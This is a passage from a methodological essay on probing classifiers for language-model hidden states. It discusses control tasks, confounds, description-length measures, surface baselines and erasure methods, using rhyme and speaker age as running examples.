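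A model with random weights is a tougher comparison, because its hidden states still mix information from the current word and its neighbours. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) probed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after randomising its weights. The accuracy of a linear probe for part of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. Always guessing the most common tag would give 12.6%, so even the random model's hidden states were useful to the probe.

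Hewitt and Liang's untrained network reached 96.3% on a similar task. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team randomised. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, while Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word embeddings and left only the network on top of them untrained. A paper that reports a "random model" baseline needs to specify which parts were random.

### Control tasks for rhyme and speaker age

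Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Rhyme is a property of two words and age is a property of the speaker, so neither belongs to a single word. The two constructions below are illustrations with invented numbers, not published experiments.

In a control task for speaker age, the natural unit to relabel is the speaker. Suppose we have 20 utterances from each of 60 speakers, with 20 speakers in each of three age bands. We shuffle the age bands among the speakers and give all of a speaker's utterances the same new label. A 62-year-old may now be labelled "under 25" every time she appears, and the probe can only get this right by learning to identify her.

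For rhyme, we can build a control from rhyme classes, groups of words that all rhyme with each other, such as "night", "kite" and "white". We shuffle the words among the classes, so that "night", "table" and "cough" may end up together, and count a pair as positive when its two words are in the same class. As with real rhymes, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but the matches have nothing to do with sound. Few of the original pairs would still match, so we have to draw new pairs from the same words. This makes the control slightly looser than Hewitt and Liang's, which keeps the inputs the same.

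We should also copy any imbalance in the original pairs into the fake rhymes. Suppose the words are split into two halves, and each word is paired only with words from its own half. In one half, 90% of the pairs are labelled as rhymes, and in the other, 10% are. A probe that has learned which half each word belongs to will be right about 90% of the time on both the real and the fake rhymes.

The results might look like this:

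| Task | Random folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, real labels | 93% | 70% |
| Rhyme, control labels | 90% | 50% |
| Age band, real labels | 88% | 50% |
| Age band, control labels | 82% | 33% |

With random folds, the same words and speakers appear in both the training and test sets. The rhyme probe scores 93% on real rhymes and 90% on fake ones, a selectivity of only 3 points. With grouped folds, no test word or speaker appears in training, so $s = 0$ in Hewitt and Liang's formula, only $c$ is left, and the control scores fall to chance. The real scores fall too, but selectivity rises to 20 points for rhyme and 17 for age.

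Under grouped folds, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance, so a control task adds little to the measurement, but it does check the split. If the control score for age stays well above 33%, that suggests some speakers are on both sides of the split, perhaps under two usernames. One shuffle isn't enough to tell, because with 60 speakers the standard error around 33% is about six points. It is better to repeat the shuffle at least a hundred times and see where the real score falls among the control scores.

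For rhyme there is another way to make memorising words useless, which is to balance the pairs. Consider four of them:

- "night, kite" (rhyme)
- "cough, trough" (rhyme)
- "night, trough" (no rhyme)
- "cough, kite" (no rhyme)

Suppose a probe's score is only a sum of one number for the first word, one for the second and a constant $b$. To get the two rhymes right, both of their scores must be positive, so

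$$u_{\text{night}} + v_{\text{kite}} + u_{\text{cough}} + v_{\text{trough}} + 2b > 0$$

The probe gets the other two right only if both of their scores are negative. But those scores add up to the same sum, which would then have to be below zero. No choice of numbers works, so such a probe gets at most three of the four pairs right. If a linear probe labels all four correctly, the hidden state must contain something about the combination of the two words, because the probe cannot build it from separate facts about each word.

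### When position is what recurs

A probe can memorise position in the text as well as words and speakers. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which studies chain-of-thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They took the hidden state at each token of these steps and copied it into a second run of the same model, which had to answer directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state.

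All the states from one question went into the same fold. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.836. But states early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far along the chain a state is. Splitting by question doesn't prevent this, since the chain for every question has a first token, a second token and so on.

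Mehrafarin and Konstas used two control labellings. The "origin" control gives each position one random label, so the tenth state, for example, might be labelled as recovering in every question. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. The "within-position" control keeps the real share of recovering states at each position but shuffles which questions they belong to. A probe can beat chance on this second control only by learning how often states at each position recover.

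| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin scores are well above 0.5, so the probes can read position from the hidden states to some extent. The within-position scores are more relevant to the original worry. For Llama, a probe can score only about 0.55 from the success rate at each position, so most of its 0.836 must come from something else. On one task, Causal Judgement, the probe for Qwen had an AUC of only 0.524 on the real labels, slightly below its score on the origin control.

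The controls don't show what that something else is. Some questions may be easier than others, with more recovering states at every position. The within-position shuffle removes this pattern too, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would also beat this control. To rule this out, one could shuffle the labels within each question instead.

A similar design could be useful for speaker age. If the older speakers in a dataset mostly write about gardening, shuffling ages only among speakers who write about the same topic would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from topic.

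### Should a probe be weak?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector $h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $z$:

$$I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. No probe can have an expected loss $L$ on new examples below $H(z \mid h)$, so

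$$I(z;h) \ge H(z) - L$$

If half of the pairs rhyme, $H(z)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the vectors hold at least 0.4 bits of information about rhyme. If a larger probe lowers the loss to 0.3 bits, they hold at least 0.7. The larger probe gives the better estimate, and the argument doesn't depend on how simple the probe is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe. They argue that there is no information-theoretic distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that finds linguistic structure.

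The mathematics is right, but mutual information is the wrong measure for many of the questions people use probes to answer. No layer can add information about the input, so a model that only copied the spelling of both words through its layers would score as high on this measure as one that had computed their pronunciation.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the distinction between what a representation contains and what the probe learns is also valid in information-theoretic terms. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed replacing control tasks with control functions. A control function removes part of the vector, for example everything except which word it belongs to, and the researcher measures how much information about the property is lost. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that the errors of control tasks and control functions are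 the same apart from irrelevant terms, and in their experiments both methods mostly favoured the same probes.

Voita and Titov suggested counting the effort as well as the result. Their method, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), imagines a sender and a receiver who both have the model's vectors, while only the sender has the labels. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit them. One version, the online code, works in steps:

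1. Send a small first batch of labels without any compression.
2. Let both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

A label that the probe predicted with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, while one that it gave a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3. The total is small only if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. A probe that has to memorise each word separately pays a high price for every new word. (A second version, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels.)

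Voita and Titov compared part-of-speech tagging with its control task on the layers of ELMo. For a probe with two hidden layers of 500 units, the results were:

| Layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Online code, real task | Online code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 96.2% | 170 kilobits | 313 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.8% | 92.1% | 93 kilobits | 547 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.1% | 86.5% | 112 kilobits | 755 kilobits |

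At layer 0 the vectors don't yet depend on context. They are enough to predict the control labels, which depend only on the word, but not the real tags, since "run" can be a noun or a verb. Accuracy on the control labels is therefore higher than accuracy on the real tags, so selectivity is negative. But the control labels take almost twice as many bits as the real tags, so the real tags are still much easier to learn. At layer 1 the accuracies are only 5.7 points apart, but the control labels take nearly six times as many bits.

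Code length also depends less on the size of the probe. When Voita and Titov cut the hidden layers from 500 units to 100, selectivity at layer 1 nearly doubled, from 5.7 to 10.7, while the code for the real task only shrank from 93 to 91 kilobits. This makes code length better for comparing results from different papers, although Belinkov notes that it still depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the model. He also cites a simpler proposal, from a separate paper by Pimentel and others, to report accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex. For rhyme, that could mean testing a linear probe and a few small networks on the same new words.

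### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Li and colleagues ran into a problem when they used a control task to judge a new kind of probe. Instead of training a separate classifier, they trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, that gets the frozen model to output the label itself. On GPT-2 with random weights this method scored 13.1% for part of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. It seemed unable to learn the task by itself. But on the trained GPT-2 it did better on the control task than either of the ordinary probes, which made it the least selective of the three:

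| Probe | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

For all three methods, control accuracy was much lower on the random version of GPT-2 than on the trained one. If it depended only on the probe's ability to memorise, it should have been about the same on both. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy also depends on the vectors. This makes sense, because the probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the label, and training seems to have made GPT-2's words easier to tell apart.

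The case for the prefix method is less convincing. A prefix works through the whole network, so its failure on random weights may show only that an untrained network is hard to steer. With a trained network, a prefix could still memorise many labels, as its 74.5% on the control task suggests.

Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing different probes on the same vectors. Across layers or models, it can change because rhyme accuracy changes, because control accuracy changes, or both. If rhyme accuracy stays at 75% from one layer to the next while control accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, selectivity rises from 5 to 20 points, even though the probe predicts rhyme no better. Papers that compare layers should report both accuracies so readers can see which one changed.

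## Could the probe be reading something that merely goes along with the property?

A probe can succeed without reading the property if it reads a confound, which is another feature that goes along with the property in the data. Grouped folds and control tasks can't detect this, though they can detect a probe that recognises individual words or speakers.

### How a confound passes both checks

Suppose we have 500 texts by older speakers and 500 by younger ones, each from a different person. Gardening comes up in 400 of the older speakers' texts and 100 of the younger speakers'. A probe that detects only gardening will classify 400 texts from each group correctly, so its accuracy is 80%.

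Cross-validation won't show whether the probe is reading age or mentions of gardening, because new speakers from the same source mention gardening at the same rates. A control task won't show this either. If we shuffle the ages among the speakers, gardening no longer predicts the label, so the control score falls to about 50% and the probe gets a good selectivity score of 30 points. More data would only narrow the error bars around the probe's 80% accuracy.

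A rhyme probe could similarly be detecting spelling. If the two words share their last three letters in 80% of the rhyming pairs and 20% of the non-rhyming pairs, a probe that detects only the shared ending will score 80%. Liao and Shi excluded rhyming pairs that share their last three letters, but weaker spelling patterns could remain.

Language models certainly have information about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for the letters of a word. In all 16, the vectors at the word's own tokens predicted its first, last and most frequent letters better than simple facts such as its length did. For the last letter, 73% of that advantage was already there in the token embedding. (Some of this may be token recognition, since a test word can end in the same token as a training word.)

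Speaker age is harder to test for than rhyme because it can't be cleanly separated from its correlates. Rhyme can be defined without mentioning spelling, but a text can reveal age only through signs such as topic, slang and references to grandchildren. If the goal is just to guess ages, it is reasonable to use a topic such as gardening. But gardening is a confound for the claim that the model represents age, because a representation of age should also respond to other signs and should still work when everyone is writing about gardening.

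### Detecting a concept that isn't there

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested what a probe does when the concept it is meant to find is missing. One of their experiments used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The main task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the concept to probe for was negation, meaning that the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never". They proceeded as follows:

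1. Select only sentence pairs without negation words.
2. Train RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to detect contradictions in these pairs. Negation never varies, so the model can't learn to rely on it.
3. Build new datasets in which negation and contradiction go together to different degrees.
4. On each of these, train a probe to predict negation from the model's vectors.

They measured how closely the two labels go together by the share of examples on which they agree:

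$$\kappa = \frac{\text{examples where the two labels agree}}{\text{all examples}}$$

With balanced labels, $\kappa = 0.5$ means that one label says nothing about the other, and $\kappa = 1$ means that they always match. In the gardening example $\kappa$ is 0.8. (This is not the usual correlation coefficient, which for balanced labels equals $2\kappa - 1$, or 0.6 here.)

At $\kappa = 0.5$ the probe for negation was right about 50% of the time, as it should be if negation is missing from the vectors. Its accuracy rose with $\kappa$ because the vectors contained information about contradiction, which the probe used to predict negation. The same happened with artificial sentences, where the main task was to spot number words such as "fifteen" and the missing concept was sentence length.

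The model was the same at every value of $\kappa$, so the rise must come from the data. The main evidence that negation was missing is the 50% score itself, but RoBERTa met plenty of negation before step 2, so its vectors may hold traces that the probe missed.

An accuracy of 80% at $\kappa = 0.8$ is therefore what we should expect from vectors that contain the confound but not the concept. Vectors with a noisy version of the concept could give the same score, so it doesn't prove that the concept is absent either. Training the probe on data balanced so that $\kappa = 0.5$ is more informative. When Kumar and colleagues did this with vectors that contained the concept, the probe's accuracy was about 94.5%, and it rose further when they reintroduced the correlated feature.

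We might hope that a probe would ignore the confound if the property were easy to read. Kumar and colleagues proved that this isn't guaranteed, even when the property alone would allow perfect accuracy. Suppose each vector has just two numbers, one for the property and one for the confound, and there are four training items:

| Item | Label | Property | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | 1 | 1 |
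| B | + | 3 | −1 |
| C | − | −1 | −1 |
| D | − | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the property classifies all four items correctly, and the items closest to its boundary, A and C, are at a distance of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies all four correctly, but every item is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its boundary. Training for the widest gap between the classes will therefore favor the sum. (Under mild conditions, logistic regression without a penalty reaches the same solution if trained for long enough.) The two probes disagree only on new items such as $(0.5, -1)$, which the first puts in the positive class and the second puts in the negative one.

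The problem also affects methods that use a probe to decide what to delete from a vector. Kumar and colleagues took a contradiction classifier that didn't use negation, then repeatedly trained a probe for negation and deleted the direction it had learned. The classifier's accuracy fell to 50% at every value of $\kappa$ they tried above 0.5, even though the deletions should have made no difference to it.

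### What word counts already contain

The gardening confound comes from how someone collected a dataset, but others come from language itself, because people use different words when they write about different things.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted linear probes to the GloVe and Word2Vec vectors for 100 cities and 194 historical figures. GloVe and Word2Vec are older methods that build static word embeddings from the words that tend to appear near each word. The probes used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the mean, and negative for worse ones.

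| What the probe predicts | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mean temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Year the city was founded | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| GDP per person | −2.58 | −0.97 |
| Population | −2.96 | −1.77 |
| Birth year of a historical figure | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Each of these numbers is rough because the test set has only about 20 cities, though ten other splits gave similar averages for latitude and longitude. The predicted birth years were off by about 350 years on average, so the probe mostly distinguishes eras.

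Much of the geographic signal comes from recognisable vocabulary. The vectors for warm cities are close to those for "dengue" and "coconut", while the vectors for cold cities are closer to those for "chemist" and "skiing". When Barenholtz removed the 20 dimensions that best capture country names, the $R^2$ for latitude in GloVe fell by 0.41. Removing 105 of the 300 dimensions, chosen to cover country names, climate and four other kinds of vocabulary, lowered it from 0.71 to 0.27. Removing 105 random dimensions lowered it by only 0.05.

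Gurnee and Tegmark reported an $R^2$ of 0.91 for city coordinates in Llama 2 70B and took such results as evidence of the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz responded that a linear probe's success cannot show this by itself, since counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. To show that a large model has more than this rough map, researchers would need to find detail or generalisation that static vectors can't match.

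I can't refute this argument, but it doesn't show that large models lack a map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim it does.

The gap between 0.91 and the scores in the table can't settle the matter, because the two studies used different cities and very different amounts of data.

The same comparison would be useful for speaker age. If a probe on the average of a text's static word vectors does as well as a probe on the hidden states, the hidden-state probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model's layers have computed anything about age. For rhyme, static vectors are a weaker baseline, because a linear probe can't reliably label balanced pairs from a separate vector for each word.

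### Running the probe in reverse

A probe's accuracy doesn't reveal which features it relied on, or how much each one matters to the hidden state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an "encoding probe", which predicts the hidden state from a list of named features:

$$\hat{h} = W_1 f_1 + W_2 f_2 + \dots + W_K f_K + b$$

Each $f_k$ is a group of features written as numbers, such as the speaker's identity or the word's grammatical role. Ridge regression finds the weights $W_k$ and $b$ that bring the prediction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the real hidden state. The score is the unexplained variance on held-out data, $\text{UV} = 1 - R^2$. To measure what a feature contributes beyond the others, Shen and colleagues remove it, refit the regression and see how much worse the prediction gets:

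$$\text{contribution of } f_k = \text{UV}(\text{all features except } f_k) - \text{UV}(\text{all features})$$

Suppose we did this for age and topic, and the unexplained variance was 0.60 with both, 0.61 without age, 0.66 without topic and 0.70 without either. Topic explains 0.06 of the variance that age doesn't, and age explains only 0.01 that topic doesn't. Either feature could explain the remaining 0.03, and this method can't determine which one does.

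The results on speaker identity come from recorded speech, not text. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But speaker identity explained relatively little of the variance in the model's vectors. When an encoding probe predicted the vectors from a set of features, removing the acoustic or the phonetic features worsened its predictions more than removing speaker identity did. The high accuracy for speakers therefore doesn't show that the vectors are mostly about the speaker.

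This changed after Shen and colleagues trained the model further to identify speakers. In its top layers, the unexplained variance was close to 1 when the speaker's identity was left out, and leaving out the acoustic or phonetic features hardly changed it. Yet an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers better than the majority baseline.

For syntax, they compared grammatical features with static word vectors, in both BERT and the speech models. Removing the grammatical features made the predictions worse, though less so than removing the word vectors, so they conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what the words explain. I would want two things ruled out before accepting that conclusion.

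The grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, which aren't syntax in the usual sense. The static vectors predicted a word's part of speech correctly only 62.8% of the time, so they leave out some of the information in the word itself.

The measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe a feature. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. Comparing one feature across models is therefore safer than ranking features within a model. The method controls only for features that someone thought to include.

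### A baseline that sees only the surface

A simpler check is to train a classifier on surface features of the text, using the same labels and the same split as the probe. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for chatbot requests in *Structured but Silent*. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

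| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same plus short strings of letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from a separate model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the main test, 94% accuracy looks much less impressive compared with 86% than with 12.5%. The hidden states still add information that these baselines lack.

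How much signal a probe appears to find depends on what the baseline includes. Acharya and colleagues probed the last token of a sentence that mentioned a word without asking about its letters. The probe for the word's last letter seemed to keep half the signal it had when the prompt did ask, if the baseline was always guessing the most common answer. It kept none when the baseline was instead a set of predictors given the word's length and which letters it contained.

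They also had trouble removing confounds from a task about how often a given letter occurs in a word. Long words tended to have higher counts, so length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer. They rebuilt the dataset so that length no longer predicted the answer, but the number of repeated letters still predicted it 59% of the time, and the letter in question 46% (about half of the items with three occurrences asked about "e"). They had to deal with these confounds as well before most of the probes beat the baseline. An age dataset balanced for gardening could easily still be confounded by slang or text length.

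A probe that beats the baseline may still rely on a confound that the baseline couldn't detect. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline that uses only token counts, which would miss any confound that depends on word order. A probe that only ties with the baseline may still be using genuine evidence of the property, such as the word "grandchildren" for speaker age, because a good baseline will use that evidence too.

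### Items where the confound and the property disagree

In the gardening example, 200 of the 1,000 texts go against the pattern: the younger speakers who mention gardening and the older ones who don't. Suppose another probe ignores gardening and gets 80% by reading other signs of age, equally well in every group. Only the texts that go against the pattern show which probe is which:

| Probe | All texts | Gardening fits age (800 texts) | Gardening misleads (200 texts) |
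|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only gardening | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads other signs of age | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Useful test pairs for rhyme include "cough, tough", which look as if they should rhyme but don't, and "night, kite", which rhyme but don't look alike.

Kumar and colleagues turn this comparison into a "spuriousness score":

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{A}{A^*} \right|$$

Here $A$ is the probe's accuracy on the items where the confound misleads, and $A^*$ is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same items. The clean probe is trained on data in which the confound never varies. If it gets 80%, the gardening probe scores 1 and the other probe scores 0.

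Choo and colleagues wrote a separate test set to check this, with the help of language models. One of its 220 requests asks how many cables a report called "Current Stock" lists. The title makes it seem that the model needs to look up live data, but the request itself gives the number. The accuracy of the probes on Llama fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, so they seem to rely partly on surface cues, though less than the baselines, which fell below 40%. The probe for whether a request changes anything in the world still got 97% on requests whose wording was misleading about that property, while the other two probes got 73% and 67% on the requests aimed at them.

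Some of the drop in accuracy may have another cause, since requests written to mislead are unusual in other ways too. Including equally odd requests whose wording points to the right answer would help separate these causes. The property may also be present in the vectors even when the score is low, because the probe may have learned an easier cue. In that case, retraining it on balanced data could raise the score. A test like this covers only the confounds that its writers thought of.

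### A new topic or genre

Researchers can test the probe on a different kind of text to guard against confounds they haven't thought of. For speaker age, they could train it on forum posts about gardening and test it on film reviews. For rhyme, they could train it on lists of word pairs and test it on lines of verse.

Choo and colleagues' main test included 400 requests from five subject areas absent from the training scenarios, 200 based mainly on other published datasets, and 320 from familiar areas. The 94.0% result covers all three groups. However, language models wrote the requests from the new areas and many of those in the training set, so the probe could have relied on habits of style common to both.

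Even successful transfer can depend on surface similarity. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes for grammaticality across 40 datasets. Transfer between two datasets was related to how similar they were in sentence length, shared words and the model's vectors. After accounting for all three, the probes still did much better than chance, so similarity explains only part of the result. A speaker-age probe that transfers from forum posts to film reviews might likewise depend on something like how often people use exclamation marks, if that differs between older and younger speakers in both datasets.

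A probe's failure on a new genre is hard to interpret too. People may show their age differently in a film review than in a forum post, so the probe could have found real signs of age that don't carry over. Or the new genre may shift all the scores in one direction, so that the probe labels nearly everyone "older" while still giving older speakers higher scores. Accuracy would then fall to about 50%, but AUC, which depends only on the ranking, would stay high. Reporting both lets readers tell a shift in scores from a probe that no longer works.

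## How can one test whether the model uses what a probe decodes?

The model's output plays no part in training a probe for speaker age, so the probe might decode information that has no effect on what the model writes, even if it works on new speakers, in a new genre and when topics are balanced. To find out whether the model uses speaker age, researchers have to intervene on the model.

### Decodable but not needed

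In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained a second set of models on an equally large sample in which tense varied, then probed both sets on the same sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular. These are the results for a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence:

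| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe was a small neural network, not a linear one. Much of the signal it picked up came from the GloVe word embeddings the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Even then, whether tense had varied in training made almost no difference to accuracy.

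They also built a toy task in which a network determined whether two strings began with the same letter. They put the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. A probe still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy far above chance. It was less accurate on networks with smaller hidden states, which may have less room for information irrelevant to the task.

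These were small networks, each trained for one narrow task. A language model learns to predict the next word in all kinds of text, and almost any property of a text helps with some of those predictions. Rhyme helps predict the last word of a line of verse, and a writer's age might help predict slang, so it is hard to argue that a language model never needed rhyme. Researchers can instead intervene on the trained model to test whether it uses rhyme on a given kind of text.

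### Erasure

One kind of intervention is to delete the property and see what the model can no longer do. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, divided by their length so that $w$ has length 1. The part of a hidden state $h$ that lies along $w$ is $(w \cdot h)\,w$, and subtracting it gives

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so we subtract $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ and get $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's weighted sum is now $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. The sum becomes 0 for every other hidden state too, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them.

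A different probe may still succeed, because the vectors still differ in other directions. Erasure therefore repeats the step:

1. Fit a probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of every hidden state.
3. Fit a new probe on the projected states.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Run the model with all of these directions deleted and compare its output with the normal output.

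Steps 1 to 4 are usually called iterative nullspace projection. With more than two classes, each probe has several rows of weights, so each round deletes several directions.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method on BERT. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the hidden states after the last layer, then had BERT predict the word at each position. The input contained the word itself, so BERT got about 94% right before any erasure. Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

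| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
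| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but erasing them from BERT's last layer did not make its predictions worse. In a second experiment, which hid the word to be predicted, erasing them from some of the middle layers made the predictions worse. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and the last layer might still carry information that the model no longer uses.

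There is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech. With the word hidden, erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" changed to "rotate", "say" and "final". A model without part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake, so the errors are stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy alone.

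Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for prediction, but their data hardly support this. To remove the information about these relations, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases.

One check on whether the erasure had removed more than the property was to give the correct labels back to the model and retrain its final step. For the 12 tags, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the labels were enough to make up for the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%.

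Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of erasure. Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of 8.5 (presumably 0.085, since the coefficient cannot exceed 1), with a p-value of 0.87. But with six data points, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, and the effects also depend on how many directions each erasure deleted. The phrase-boundary result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode and make no difference to the output. Determining whether accuracy and use are unrelated in general would require testing many more properties.

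The method removes only the information that a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers while leaving the word visible in the input. Probes on later layers still came within about 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy, so those layers had evidently recovered the tags from the information that remained.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

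Researchers often test whether a model needs a property by deleting only the first direction the probe finds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that they are not justified in concluding that the model needed the property if its accuracy drops, or that it didn't if accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the hidden state contains two copies of the property, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to read only the first. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though the property is still there. If they read the second, the model carries on as normal and seems not to need the property, when in fact it is using it. (A probe with a penalty on large weights would read two identical copies equally, and deleting its direction would remove both. Copies in a real model are unlikely to be identical.)

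The remedy is to fit a new probe after the deletion. Jiang tried this on small networks of several designs, most with hidden states of 128 numbers, trained on three tasks:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even.
- $S_3$: which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of rearrangements.
- Dyck depth: how many brackets are currently open.

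In each task, the probe's label is also the answer the network has to give, so the network needs the property, and a good test should detect this.

Deleting one direction barely changed what a new probe could decode. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. In a Transformer, the design behind most language models, the score for bracket depth was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In Mamba, which keeps a running state instead of using attention, the score for Parity was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

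The networks' accuracy on Parity and $S_3$ fell by at most 4.9% of the gap between normal performance and chance, which would suggest that they didn't need the property. An appendix lists larger drops on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, so this figure is less certain than the refitting result. Deleting up to 100 directions suggested that the networks did need the property. Accuracy fell by 78% to 98% of the gap in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while random deletions of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 3.9% of the gap.

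However, most of these erasures were incomplete. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still decode Parity from an LSTM, an older kind of network, with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's argument, a drop in the LSTM's performance then can't show that it needed the property. The clearest case is Mamba-2 on Parity. After about 66 deletions, a new probe scored 51.7%, close to chance, and the network lost 97% of the gap, while random deletions did not lower its performance. Even this result is not very surprising, because the erasure was in the last of four layers, and the network's output depends almost directly on that layer. It confirms that the test works when the answer is known.

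In one Mamba run, by contrast, 23 deletions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. The network presumably held the property in a form that no linear probe could decode.

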